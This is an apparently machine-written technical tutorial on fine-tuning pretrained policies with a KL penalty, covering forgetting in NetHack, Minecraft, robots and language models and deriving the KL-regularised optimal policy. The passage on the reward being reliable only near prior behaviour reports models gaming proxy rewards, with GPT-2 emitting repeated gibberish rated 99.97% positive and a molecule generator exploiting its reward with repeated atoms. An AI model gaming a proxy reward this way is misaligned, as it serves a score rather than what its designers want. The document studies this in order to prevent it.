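# Fine-tuning a pretrained policy toward a new objective while staying close to its prior behaviour

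## Terms and reasons for staying close to a trained policy

Machine-learning systems often learn in stages. A system first learns broad skills by imitating a large record of behaviour, such as text from the internet or videos of people playing a game. Its designers then train it on a narrower objective that they can score, such as winning points or writing answers that people prefer. This later training tends to damage skills the system already had, so designers commonly add a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour.

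*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives a small-scale example from NetHack, a video game in which players descend through dungeon levels that the game generates afresh for each run, and must navigate, fight and forage to do well. The strongest automatic player at the time was AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules. The researchers took a neural network that had learned to copy AutoAscend from 115 billion recorded steps of play, and trained it further on the game's score. Before this further training, the network scored a little over 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Training on the score alone made it worse, but adding a penalty for departing from the copied behaviour raised its score above 10,000.

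The apprentice's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent does, here the game's points. *Behavioural cloning* means learning a policy by predicting a demonstrator's actions. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) uses no demonstrator. The agent acts, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The *reference policy*, π0, is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before the further training. Designers measure the policy's distance from this copy.

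The same terms fit language models. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes *pretraining* as learning from huge collections of text to predict each token from those before it, which amounts to behavioural cloning of everyone who wrote the text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the training on fixed example outputs, such as good answers to questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists two kinds of training that can follow SFT. One trains the model toward human preferences, typically by RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learned model of human judgement supplies the reward. The other is RL on problems whose answers a program can check.

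*Catastrophic forgetting* is a sharp loss of earlier skills caused by training on something else. In language models, it can harm reasoning and safety behaviour as well as accuracy on particular tasks, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026). In robotics, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a central failure of RL fine-tuning, especially when the reward is narrow compared with the range of behaviour in the pretrained model.

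### Measuring distance between policies

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is the average, over actions drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

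Swapping P and Q changes the answer. Suppose the apprentice stands at a staircase and can go down or keep exploring. The reference policy picks each half the time; after training, the policy goes down 99 times in 100. Then

KL(π‖π0) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats,

KL(π0‖π) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

Suppose the reference policy π0 splits evenly between exploring and going down. If the trained policy π stops exploring, KL(π‖π0) rises only to ln 2, about 0.69, while KL(π0‖π) becomes infinite. If instead the reference goes down 99 times in 100 and the trained policy splits evenly, KL(π‖π0) is about 1.61 and KL(π0‖π) is about 0.64. KL(π‖π0), the *reverse KL*, therefore penalizes a policy heavily for taking up an action the reference almost never took and lightly for abandoning one it often took, so a policy can lose a skill with only a small penalty.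 KL(π0‖π), the *forward KL*, does the opposite.

Reverse KL is nonetheless the usual penalty in RL, partly because designers can estimate it from outputs that the policy already produces. The *penalty coefficient*, β, is the number of units of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. At β = 2, the apprentice's new habit at the staircase must earn about 1.3 extra points to offset its penalty. Designers also choose, separately, the situations in which to compare the two policies. The most successful NetHack penalty used KL(π0‖π), but computed it in the situations that the new policy reached.

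### Where the penalty came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the penalty to pretrained sequence models. They took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy. Earlier researchers had used pretraining mainly as a starting point for RL, which then overwrote what the network had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep that learning because hand-written rewards are incomplete and not fully trustworthy. They also wanted varied output, which the reverse KL encourages through a term that favours spreading probability over many actions.

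Their main test was generating melodies. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used RL to reward it for following rules of music theory, with a frozen copy of the network as the prior. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch; after RL, almost none did. A comparison model trained on the rules alone produced notes to which the original network gave an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 available actions would achieve. The models trained with the prior stayed well above that, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's. But the listeners did not hear the rules-only model, so their preference supports the music-theory rewards rather than staying close to the prior. The evidence for staying close is the higher probabilities, which the training objective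 itself pushes up.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and RL maximised that model's score minus β · ln(π/π0) for each output. The penalty was meant to keep the output varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was also meant to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because people judged only whether they were, say, cheerful. Ziegler and colleagues did not list preserving skills on unrelated tasks as a purpose.

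According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty, usually with the instruction-tuned model as the reference. Korbak interprets this as Bayesian inference, in which the pretrained model is the prior and the reward provides evidence about human preferences. This interpretation is based on a formula in which the best policy under the penalty is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

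### Three reasons to stay close

Designers may sometimes want to keep old skills for their own sake. An assistant trained further on mathematics, for example, should still be able to translate and should still refuse to help with a poisoning. Research on continual learning usually has this aim. Wołczyk and colleagues cared only about the score in the new task, but forgetting still lowered it because the task required old skills later on. For example, one branch of NetHack is a Sokoban puzzle, in which the player pushes boulders into place. Solving it doesn't raise the score immediately, so an agent trained on the score alone shifts toward quicker gains and loses the skill, which hurts it later in the game.

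The reward may also be reliable only near the behaviour it was built for. RL often maximises a *proxy reward*, an approximation of what the designers want. Ziegler and colleagues trained their initial reward models on people's judgements of text from the original policy, and a policy that moves far away produces text unlike what those people judged. To show what can happen, they ran RL without the penalty against a classifier that rated how positive a passage sounded. The model answered every prompt with strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus for randomness, the model produced different gibberish with the same score. Encouraging variety was evidently not enough to prevent this, and the text had to stay close to something fluent.

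This argument weakens where designers can update the reward. Ziegler and colleagues collected new judgements as the policy changed, which mattered for summarising articles but made little difference for style. The argument has little force where the reward is exactly what the designers want, as NetHack's score was for Wołczyk and colleagues. Staying close to the reference policy also doesn't prevent exploits that are already probable under it. In a second experiment, on drug-like molecules, Jaques and colleagues had to patch their reward by hand because the model could exploit it with a single repeated nitrogen or a long string of carbons. Even after the patch, the model tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules, in part because the original network assigned carbon a high probability, and a standard index of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

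Finally, prior behaviour guides exploration. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a Minecraft agent cloned from about 70,000 hours of online video and then trained by RL to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a proficient player over twenty. RL from a random start earned almost no reward. When RL started from a cloned policy with extra training on the early game, and used a KL penalty toward a frozen copy of that policy, the agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The agent probably lost later skills "before their value is realized", while it was still learning to chop wood.

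This can work even if the policy is not yet competent at the skill. The cloned policy never completed the whole iron-smelting routine by itself, but it had trained on videos of people using furnaces, and the penalty was meant to preserve such latent abilities until the agent could use them. However, an agent that started from the general cloned policy, without the early-game practice, learned to build furnaces but failed to smelt anything, probably because its prior gave smelting too little probability. The experiment also does not separate the benefit of exploration from the benefit of keeping skills the task needed later, since losing a skill could hurt both exploration and later performance.

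The inputs on which to measure divergence from the trained policy depend on the reason for staying close to it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO, a popular RL algorithm for language models, computes its KL penalty on inputs from the task in training (*new-task KL*), mainly to stop the policy over-optimising its reward. The paper argues that designers should protect earlier skills by constraining the divergence on inputs from earlier tasks (*old-task KL*), and that new-task KL can substitute for it only when the tasks are close enough. *RL's Razor* (2025), however, found that new-task KL predicts forgetting after both RL and SFT.

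### Necessary and incidental loss

Fine-tuning is meant to change some old behaviour. *Necessary loss* occurs when the new reward and the old behaviour require different actions in the same situation. For example, if the demonstrator always stopped to pick up gold and the new score rewards only depth, the apprentice cannot both stop for gold and do what the reward favours. *Incidental loss* is damage to behaviour in one situation caused by training in another, and it happens because the same weights produce the behaviour in both. For example, while training on the first level, the apprentice might become worse at fighting on the fourth, which it has not yet reached, even though nothing in the reward favours that change. An ideal penalty would prevent incidental loss and permit necessary loss, but a KL divergence penalty applies to both wherever the designers measure the divergence.

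In a small experiment by Marek and colleagues, all of the forgetting was incidental to learning the new tasks. They trained a tiny language model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Each problem named its task, so no input had different correct answers in different tasks. Under ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. The forgetting disappeared when the researchers mixed in examples of the old tasks generated by a frozen copy of the model. The result held up fairly well in a more realistic test, where they trained a version of Llama with about a billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. A KL penalty on text that the model had generated beforehand almost eliminated its declines on science and general-knowledge tests.

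Incidental loss of prior behaviour is sometimes unavoidable. Marek and colleagues also trained small models on English and Spanish text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish alone. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had no spare capacity, so every gain in Spanish made its English somewhat worse, even though no sentence required two different continuations.

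Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a similar division from theory. The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when its developers make it safer. Young treats safety and each capability as directions in the model's internal activations, and defines the tax rate as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of capability directions. Some of this overlap reflects the structure of the data and remains at any model size. The rest comes from crowding many features into limited dimensions, and shrinks as the model widens unless the number of capabilities grows in proportion. These results depend on the theory's assumptions and have not yet been tested by experiment. Because the rate is a square, it is the same whether added safety lowers a capability or raises it, so it measures how entangled safety is with capabilities more than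 how much capability is lost.

The two kinds of loss are probably connected. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ordinary SFT data with text the model had generated itself, and found in the SFT data a cluster of "confident conflicts", tokens where the model was nearly certain of one continuation but the training example had another. Excluding tokens in the bottom 15% for both the model's uncertainty and the probability it gave the training example nearly eliminated the loss of general ability. This suggests that much of that loss comes from training the model against its confident predictions. However, the model cannot learn from the excluded tokens, and some of them may be corrections its designers wanted.

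## How a pretrained skill is lost during reinforcement learning

Incidental loss is a particular danger in RL because the agent's own behaviour determines what it trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, designers fix the examples in advance and shuffle them, so every part of the task turns up throughout training. An RL agent learns only from the situations it reaches, called *states*. An agent that can't yet get past the first level of a game gets no practice on later levels, so training does nothing to maintain the skills it will need there.

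Wołczyk and colleagues split a task's states into two groups. The agent can easily reach *CLOSE* states from the start, but it can reach *FAR* states only by going through CLOSE, so it rarely sees them until it has learned to handle CLOSE. Early training therefore consists almost entirely of CLOSE states, and each update changes weights that the agent's behaviour in FAR also depends on. By the time the agent reaches FAR, it may have lost the pretrained skill it needs there. Because FAR is part of the new task, this forgetting lowers the score on that task too, contrary to what researchers had commonly assumed from experience with supervised learning.

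### A two-weight example

A policy with two weights is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a game offers two actions, jump and duck, and jumping is wrong in one group of states, CLOSE, but correct in another, FAR. The policy jumps with probability σ(w1) in CLOSE and σ(w1 + w2) in FAR, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Changing w1 therefore affects both groups, while changing w2 affects only FAR.

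Suppose both weights are 2 after pretraining. In CLOSE the agent jumps with probability σ(2) = 0.88, so it plays correctly only 12% of the time. In FAR it jumps with probability σ(4) = 0.98 and is nearly always correct. When RL begins, almost all of the experience comes from CLOSE. Rewards for ducking lower w1 but don't change w2, because w2 has no effect on the agent's actions in CLOSE.

| Policy | w1 | w2 | Correct in CLOSE | Correct in FAR |
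|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 2 | 2 | 12% | 98% |
| After RL on CLOSE | −3 | 2 | 95% | 27% |
| A policy good at both | −3 | 7 | 95% | 98% |

The last row shows a policy that plays both parts well, so the task never required the agent to stop jumping in FAR. Raising w2 would have preserved the skill, but w2 changes only when the agent trains on FAR states.

The timing makes this worse, because by the time the agent can usually get through CLOSE, it has lost the skill it needs for FAR. Suppose the agent must choose correctly five times in a row to get through CLOSE. At the start it manages this about once in 40,000 attempts. When w1 has reached −3, it succeeds 78% of the time. But if FAR also takes five correct actions, the agent's chance of finishing it has dropped from 91% to about 1 in 700. If the reward comes only at the end, the agent will rarely get any signal from which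 to relearn.

Wołczyk and colleagues trained a similar two-parameter policy on a task in which an agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then carries it back to the left. The agent observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and moves right with probability σ(w·o + b), where o is the observation. The researchers started it with weights trained only on the return trip. Forgetting was worse when the apple was further away, since the untrained agent reached it less often. It also depended on how the agent had learned to walk left. The bias b has the same effect on both trips, so an agent that relied on b had to unlearn the return trip to learn the outward one. An agent that relied mostly on w had much less trouble, because the effect of w reverses when the observation changes sign. Two pretrained policies can therefore be equally good at a skill but differ in how easily later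 training destroys it.

### The state coverage gap and the imperfect cloning gap

Wołczyk and colleagues describe a *state coverage gap*, in which the pretrained policy performs well in one set of states (FAR) but has never learned how to behave in another (CLOSE). In their example, a robot can pick up and place objects but can't open drawers. If its new task is to open a drawer and then move the object inside, it has to learn to open the drawer first, and it forgets how to handle objects in the meantime.

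In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of one that can do the whole task. It is decent in both CLOSE and FAR, but its small errors accumulate, so it seldom reaches FAR. For example, a copy that makes a fatal mistake on 2% of its steps will survive a 100-step first level only 13% of the time. RL then trains the policy to correct its mistakes in CLOSE, and its performance in FAR gets worse. This gap can also arise when designers slightly change the reward between pretraining and fine-tuning.

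The choice of remedy depends on which gap is present. With a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy performs poorly in CLOSE, so designers want the agent to depart from it there. The pretrained policy performs fairly well everywhere when the gap comes from imperfect cloning.

### Kickstarting, cloning replay and episodic memory

Wołczyk and colleagues compared several ways to retain skills. *Kickstarting* adds a penalty on KL(π0‖π), measured in the states that the new policy currently visits. *Cloning replay*, which they call behavioural cloning, penalises the same divergence in states saved before fine-tuning, from the part of the task that the pretrained policy could already do. *Episodic memory* mixes old experience, including the actions and rewards, into the RL data and uses no divergence penalty. They also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights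 that mattered most for the old behaviour.

In the two-weight example, the kickstarting penalty would pull w1 back toward the old mistake. At w1 = −3 the agent correctly ducks in CLOSE, but the reference policy jumps there 88% of the time, so KL(π0‖π) is about 2.3 nats. The penalty would not directly preserve the agent's behaviour in FAR, because the agent isn't visiting FAR. Cloning replay instead measures the divergence in saved FAR states, where it is about 1.2 nats. The agent can reduce that to zero by raising w2 to 7, without losing anything it has learned in CLOSE.

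Kickstarting has no such conflict when the gap is an imperfect cloning gap, because the reference policy already behaves sensibly in CLOSE. Keeping the policy near the reference policy in CLOSE probably also limits how far the shared weights move, which would indirectly protect the policy's behaviour in FAR.

### Results in two video games and a robot task

In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues counted the first dungeon level as CLOSE and the later levels as FAR. This was an imperfect cloning gap: AutoAscend, the hand-written program, goes much deeper than the network that copied it. After training, the researchers ran each kind of agent for 1,000 games:

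| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| RL from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| RL from the copy, no retention | 647 | 1.02 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| With cloning replay | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Without a retention method, the agent finished with a lower score than one that had never copied AutoAscend. Only kickstarting and cloning replay improved on the copied policy's score before fine-tuning, which was about 5,218.

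A low score could mean that the agent had lost its later skills or that it had stopped reaching the places where it could use them. To find out which, the researchers saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend first entered level 4 and had their agents continue from there. Performance fell quickly once ordinary fine-tuning began, so the agent had lost skills, while kickstarting and cloning replay consistently improved performance. The size of the gap in final scores between ordinary fine-tuning and these retention methods is harder to interpret, because the researchers also switched off a small bonus for random behaviour whenever they used a retention method.

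Their second game was Montezuma's Revenge, where the player crosses a sequence of rooms full of traps and enemies and rewards are very rare. They pretrained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1, which created a state coverage gap. The agent's success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. With cloning replay, the success rate stayed close to the original throughout, and the overall score rose above that of the agent trained without it, also at about 20 million steps. The researchers repeated the test with three other starting rooms. Cloning replay raised the overall score every time, though for Room 14 it did not prevent the drop in that room.

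The Montezuma agent kept some general ability to explore under ordinary fine-tuning, since it quickly left the first room even though pretraining had never included that room. Later on, however, the agent with cloning replay visited a wider variety of rooms than the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

The third test used a simulated robot arm that had to complete four stages in a single attempt: hammer in a nail, push an object to a given place, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. After pretraining, the robot succeeded 100% of the time on the last two stages but had not learned the first two. With cloning replay, it learned to complete all four stages in 80% of attempts, which requires an average success rate of about 95% per stage. Episodic memory came second. Ordinary fine-tuning performed virtually the same as training a new network from scratch, so the robot gained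 almost nothing from pretraining.

The robot experiments also show most clearly how the loss happens. The network had a separate output layer for each stage, and the output layers for the last two stages had nothing to train on until the robot reached those stages. The early damage must therefore have come through the layers that all four stages shared. After 100,000 steps, the policy still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions for the final stage, but its success rate there had already fallen to zero. A few bad movements can make a long manipulation task fail, so a partial change in the policy was enough to destroy the skill. When the robot eventually relearned the stage, it still gave the original policy's actions a lower probability than before, because it had found a different solution rather than simply recovering the old one.

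Wołczyk and colleagues tested this explanation by reordering the stages. When the two familiar stages came first, the robot practised them from the beginning, and ordinary fine-tuning worked as well as the retention methods or slightly better. Since the skills and the amount of new material were the same, this is strong evidence that the robot loses its old skills because of the delay before it reaches them.

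Another experiment varied the number of unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones. It scored how much pretraining helped on the familiar stages, where 0 means no advantage over a new network and 1 means perfect success throughout training. For pushing an object around a wall, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.18 with one unfamiliar stage, with a wide margin of error, and about zero with four. Cloning replay scored 0.93 with one and 0.97 with four. It still performed well with only 100 saved samples, although the robot's old skills dipped more at first than with the usual 10,000.

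### Choosing between kickstarting and replay

Kickstarting failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, as expected from the two-weight example. The reference policies in these tasks had never trained on CLOSE states, but kickstarting made the agent imitate their behaviour in those states anyway. Wołczyk and colleagues left kickstarting's scores out of the results for both tasks.

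Kickstarting has a weakness in NetHack as well. The agent sees no Sokoban puzzles early in training, because they are deeper in the dungeon, so kickstarting doesn't compare the pretrained and current policies on them. When the researchers placed agents directly in Sokoban, the kickstarted agent struggled to maintain its skill, while cloning replay kept training the agent on solutions from AutoAscend's recorded games. This made little difference in complete games, where both agents' average Sokoban scores were close to zero, probably because they rarely reached the puzzles.

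Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that kickstarting won overall because a policy which starts as a close copy of the expert may need protection only in the states it visits. Another possible reason is that AutoAscend's games contain few of the awkward positions that a weaker player gets into, so replay offers little guidance in those positions. The kickstarting penalty was also set to fade during training, while the replay penalty wasn't, which gave the kickstarted agent more freedom to improve later.

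Practical limits can determine which method to use. Cloning replay and episodic memory need old data or a way to collect some, but a designer who has only the model's weights can still use kickstarting. Episodic memory also needs an RL algorithm that can learn from another policy's experience. The algorithms used for the two video games couldn't easily do this, so episodic memory was tested only on the robot.

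All of these methods assume that the old behaviour is worth keeping. If the pretrained policy is poor, keeping the agent close to it will prevent improvement, and in some tasks designers may not know in which states the policy is good. Wołczyk and colleagues did not test networks with more than a billion parameters. Among their small robot networks, they found no clear relation between size and forgetting.

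### Minecraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* had already used a kickstarting-style penalty two years earlier, in a much larger experiment. Its agent was trained in three phases. In the second, it learned to imitate videos of the first minutes of a new game, which led it to make 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before. The third phase was about 1.4 million episodes of RL, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. During RL, the researchers penalised KL(π0‖π) in the states the agent visited and gradually reduced the penalty.

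The resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players with the same goal. It was less reliable than the human players only at the last step, making the diamond pickaxe, which it did in 2.5% of episodes and people did in 12%.

Without the penalty, the agent stalled at four items, exactly those the policy could already obtain before RL. This fits the account of CLOSE and FAR well, since only those items brought rewards from the start.

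But this comparison is weaker evidence of forgetting than the NetHack one. Without the penalty, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs at the usual learning rate, so the researchers lowered it, trying five rates and reporting the best. They suspected that, besides preserving skills, the penalty prevents overly large updates early in training. The penalty had also replaced the usual bonus for random exploration, and the run without the penalty apparently had neither. Each setting was run only once. Forgetting is a plausible explanation for the stall, but the researchers inferred it from the agent's lack of progress. They didn't run a direct test of the later skills like the one in NetHack.

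The penalty didn't preserve the agent's broader abilities either. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several Minecraft agents on 30 tasks, such as shearing sheep, climbing a mountain and building a snow golem. People watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt, which gave the RL agent a skill rating of 19.2, against 22.2 for the policy it had started from and 20.7 for the original network that had only imitated videos. The first gap is well outside the stated uncertainty of 0.8 to 0.9 per rating, while the second is less certain. Cai and colleagues remarked that the RL agent had lost most abilities outside the diamond-mining path, and it began by looking for trees wherever they placed it.

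This was the agent that could mine diamonds, so it had trained with the penalty. A kickstarting penalty protects behaviour only in the states the agent visits, and this agent spent its training working towards diamonds. The penalty had also weakened by the end. However, Cai and colleagues' test doesn't show whether the agent had lost an ability or just stopped using it. None of the three versions could take instructions, so the test measured what each did without them. An agent that has learned to seek diamonds will naturally ignore a sheep, and some of that change is unavoidable, because an agent in a forest can't both wander about and go straight for the wood.

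### Later results from robots and language models

More recent experiments support using a reference policy in RL, but also show that severe forgetting isn't inevitable. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* tested kickstarting and a form of cloning replay on OpenVLA, a large *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. After a million steps, ordinary RL succeeded in 75% of familiar simulated tasks. Adding imitation of recorded demonstrations raised this to 91%, and a kickstarting-style penalty raised it to 93%. In unfamiliar settings, the success rates were 64%, 74% and 77%. Ordinary RL needed about twice as many steps to match the kickstarted policy.

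These gains are mostly evidence that a reference policy speeds up learning. The RL policy did not start from the reference, which was a separately trained supervised policy, so the penalty mainly helped the new policy learn skills it did not yet have. The researchers also ran RL directly from the supervised policy with no penalty. Its success rate rose slowly, from 82% to 87% on familiar tasks and from 62% to 69% in unfamiliar settings, but it did not collapse as performance did in NetHack. One likely reason is that each attempt lasted only 80 steps, which limits how long the agent can stay in CLOSE before it reaches the rest of the task. The researchers also froze the main network and trained only a small set of added weights. Most settings had two training runs and some had one, and the experiment did not test whether the robot kept its skills on other tasks.

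In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a short RL run raised a language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44.8% to 47.2%. Average forgetting on other tests was only 0.2 percentage points. According to the paper, RL can improve a policy without moving it far because it changes behaviour in the states that the policy itself samples.

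This need not conflict with the game results, where training on the agent's own experience caused the trouble. The NetHack agent had to master one part of its task before it could practise another, whereas a language model can attempt any of its mathematics problems from the start of training. The language-model run was also light, with a gain of only 2.4 points, so it provides little evidence about the effects of longer training. A language model trained on tasks with many steps could face a problem closer to the NetHack agent's if it seldom gets far enough to practise the later steps.

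Robot models can also lose skills through imitation, before any RL. Developers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a network pretrained on images and text and training it further on recorded robot movements. According to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), this largely destroys the network's original ability to work with images and language. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute the loss to the mismatch between internet data and robot data. They reduced the mismatch by describing the robot's movements in ordinary words, so the network could learn them with only small changes to its weights.

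A robot model may be more resistant to forgetting after this conversion. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports such resistance in models that learn new tasks one after another. The two results are compatible if forgetting depends on how much the new training differs from the old, since one robot task usually has more in common with another than with captions and web pages.

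Wołczyk and colleagues found some support for this with their robot arm. They gave it the same two tasks twice in a row, but in the first pair they added a constant to all of its sensor readings. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting of the original versions, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused the robot to forget them completely. The pattern may not hold in general. Some earlier research on continual learning that they cite found that forgetting is worst when two tasks are moderately similar, and milder when they are nearly identical or very different.

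## The KL-penalised objective and the policy it selects

Kickstarting and cloning replay penalise KL(π0‖π). The more common penalty is on KL(π‖π0), and an exact formula gives the optimal policy under it. Training usually stops before reaching that policy, but the formula shows which policy a given β moves it toward.

### Deriving the best policy

Take a single situation, in which the policy chooses action a with probability π(a) and then receives the reward r(a). The objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

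J(π) = Σ π(a)·r(a) − β·Σ π(a)·ln[π(a)/π0(a)].

Both sums weight the actions by π(a), so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(a)·ln[π(a) / (π0(a)·e^(r(a)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities π0(a)·e^(r(a)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their total Z. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper distribution,

π*(a) = π0(a)·e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

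Z depends only on the reference policy, the reward and β, so training can't change it. Training can raise the objective only by reducing KL(π‖π*), which reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy, and the objective there equals β·ln Z.

Suppose a language model can answer a question vaguely, partly or completely. The reference policy gives these answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and they earn 0, 0.5 and 1. At β = 0.5 the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e^0, e^1 and e^2, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. These add up to 1.75, and dividing by that total gives about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The vague answer earns nothing but is still the most common, because the reference policy favoured it so strongly. Other values of β give:

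| β | Vague | Partial | Complete | Average reward | KL(π*‖π0), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 0.98 | 2.8 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |

### The trade-off between reward and divergence

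The last two columns trace a curve. No policy with the same divergence as π* can have a higher average reward, since it would then have a higher J than π*. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes this curve as the target of many RL methods. The curve is steep at first and then flattens. In the example, the first 0.25 nats raise the average reward by 0.23, while the last 0.2 nats raise it by less than 0.02.

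The slope of the curve at each optimum is β. Let λ = 1/β and increase λ by a tiny amount dλ. The average reward rises by V·dλ, where V is the variance of the reward under π*, and the divergence rises by λ·V·dλ. Their ratio is 1/λ, which is β. In the table, reward rises by about 0.66 per nat between β = 1 and β = 0.5, which falls between the slopes at those two points, as expected. Choosing β therefore means stopping where one more nat would add less than β to the reward. A designer could instead set a limit on the divergence and find the β that meets it, which is how *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) introduces the coefficient.

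*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that a policy can score nearly as well as π* only if it resembles π*. A simple version of this result follows from the formula for J. If a policy diverges no more from the reference than π* does, and its reward is within ε of π*'s, then KL(π‖π*) is at most ε/β. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the bound is 0.02 nats, so the two policies are almost the same. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.01 raises the bound to 1 nat, which leaves room for policies that score alike but behave quite differently, so the outcome of training is much less tightly determined.

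An action that the reference policy never takes also has zero probability under π*, because π* multiplies the reference probability by a finite factor. Taking it even occasionally would make the KL penalty infinite. Lowering β doesn't change this. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the highest-reward behaviour that the reference policy could already produce. Language models give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. An output with a reference probability of e^(−50) needs an extra 50β of reward to become as likely under π* as one that the reference policy produces nearly every time.

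Near-zero probabilities also cause problems during training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested reference policies for continuous actions, keeping their average actions fixed, which achieved 60% of the best performance, and varying the spread around them. As the spread shrank towards zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, training became unstable and performance fell. So an overconfident reference policy can be a poor anchor even if its typical action is reasonable.

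### Tasks with many steps

Most tasks take many steps, and an action may be worth taking for what it makes possible later. The objective then adds up, over all the steps, the reward minus β times the divergence in the state the agent has reached. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, use this objective to train simulated robots, with the output of a planning algorithm in place of a frozen copy. With π0 as the reference, their value of taking action a in state s is

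Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[Q(s′,a′) − β·ln(π(a′|s′)/π0(a′|s′))],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The value of an action now includes the penalties that the agent will incur afterwards.

In each state, the earlier derivation applies with Q in place of r. The best policy is proportional to π0(a|s)·e^(Q(s,a)/β), and the value of the state is β·ln Z, where Z is the sum of those weights over all actions. Working backwards from the last step gives the policy for the whole task.

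Including the penalty in the value changes which states the best policy favours. Suppose the reference policy starts a mathematics answer by setting up an equation half the time and by guessing the other half. It gets the right answer 90% of the time after an equation and 10% of the time after a guess. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, the two openings are equally good, since a perfect policy could be right after either. At β = 0.5, the best policy sets up an equation 80% of the time, because being right after an equation takes less KL divergence from the reference policy than being right after a guess. The penalty therefore favours states from which the reference policy already does well.

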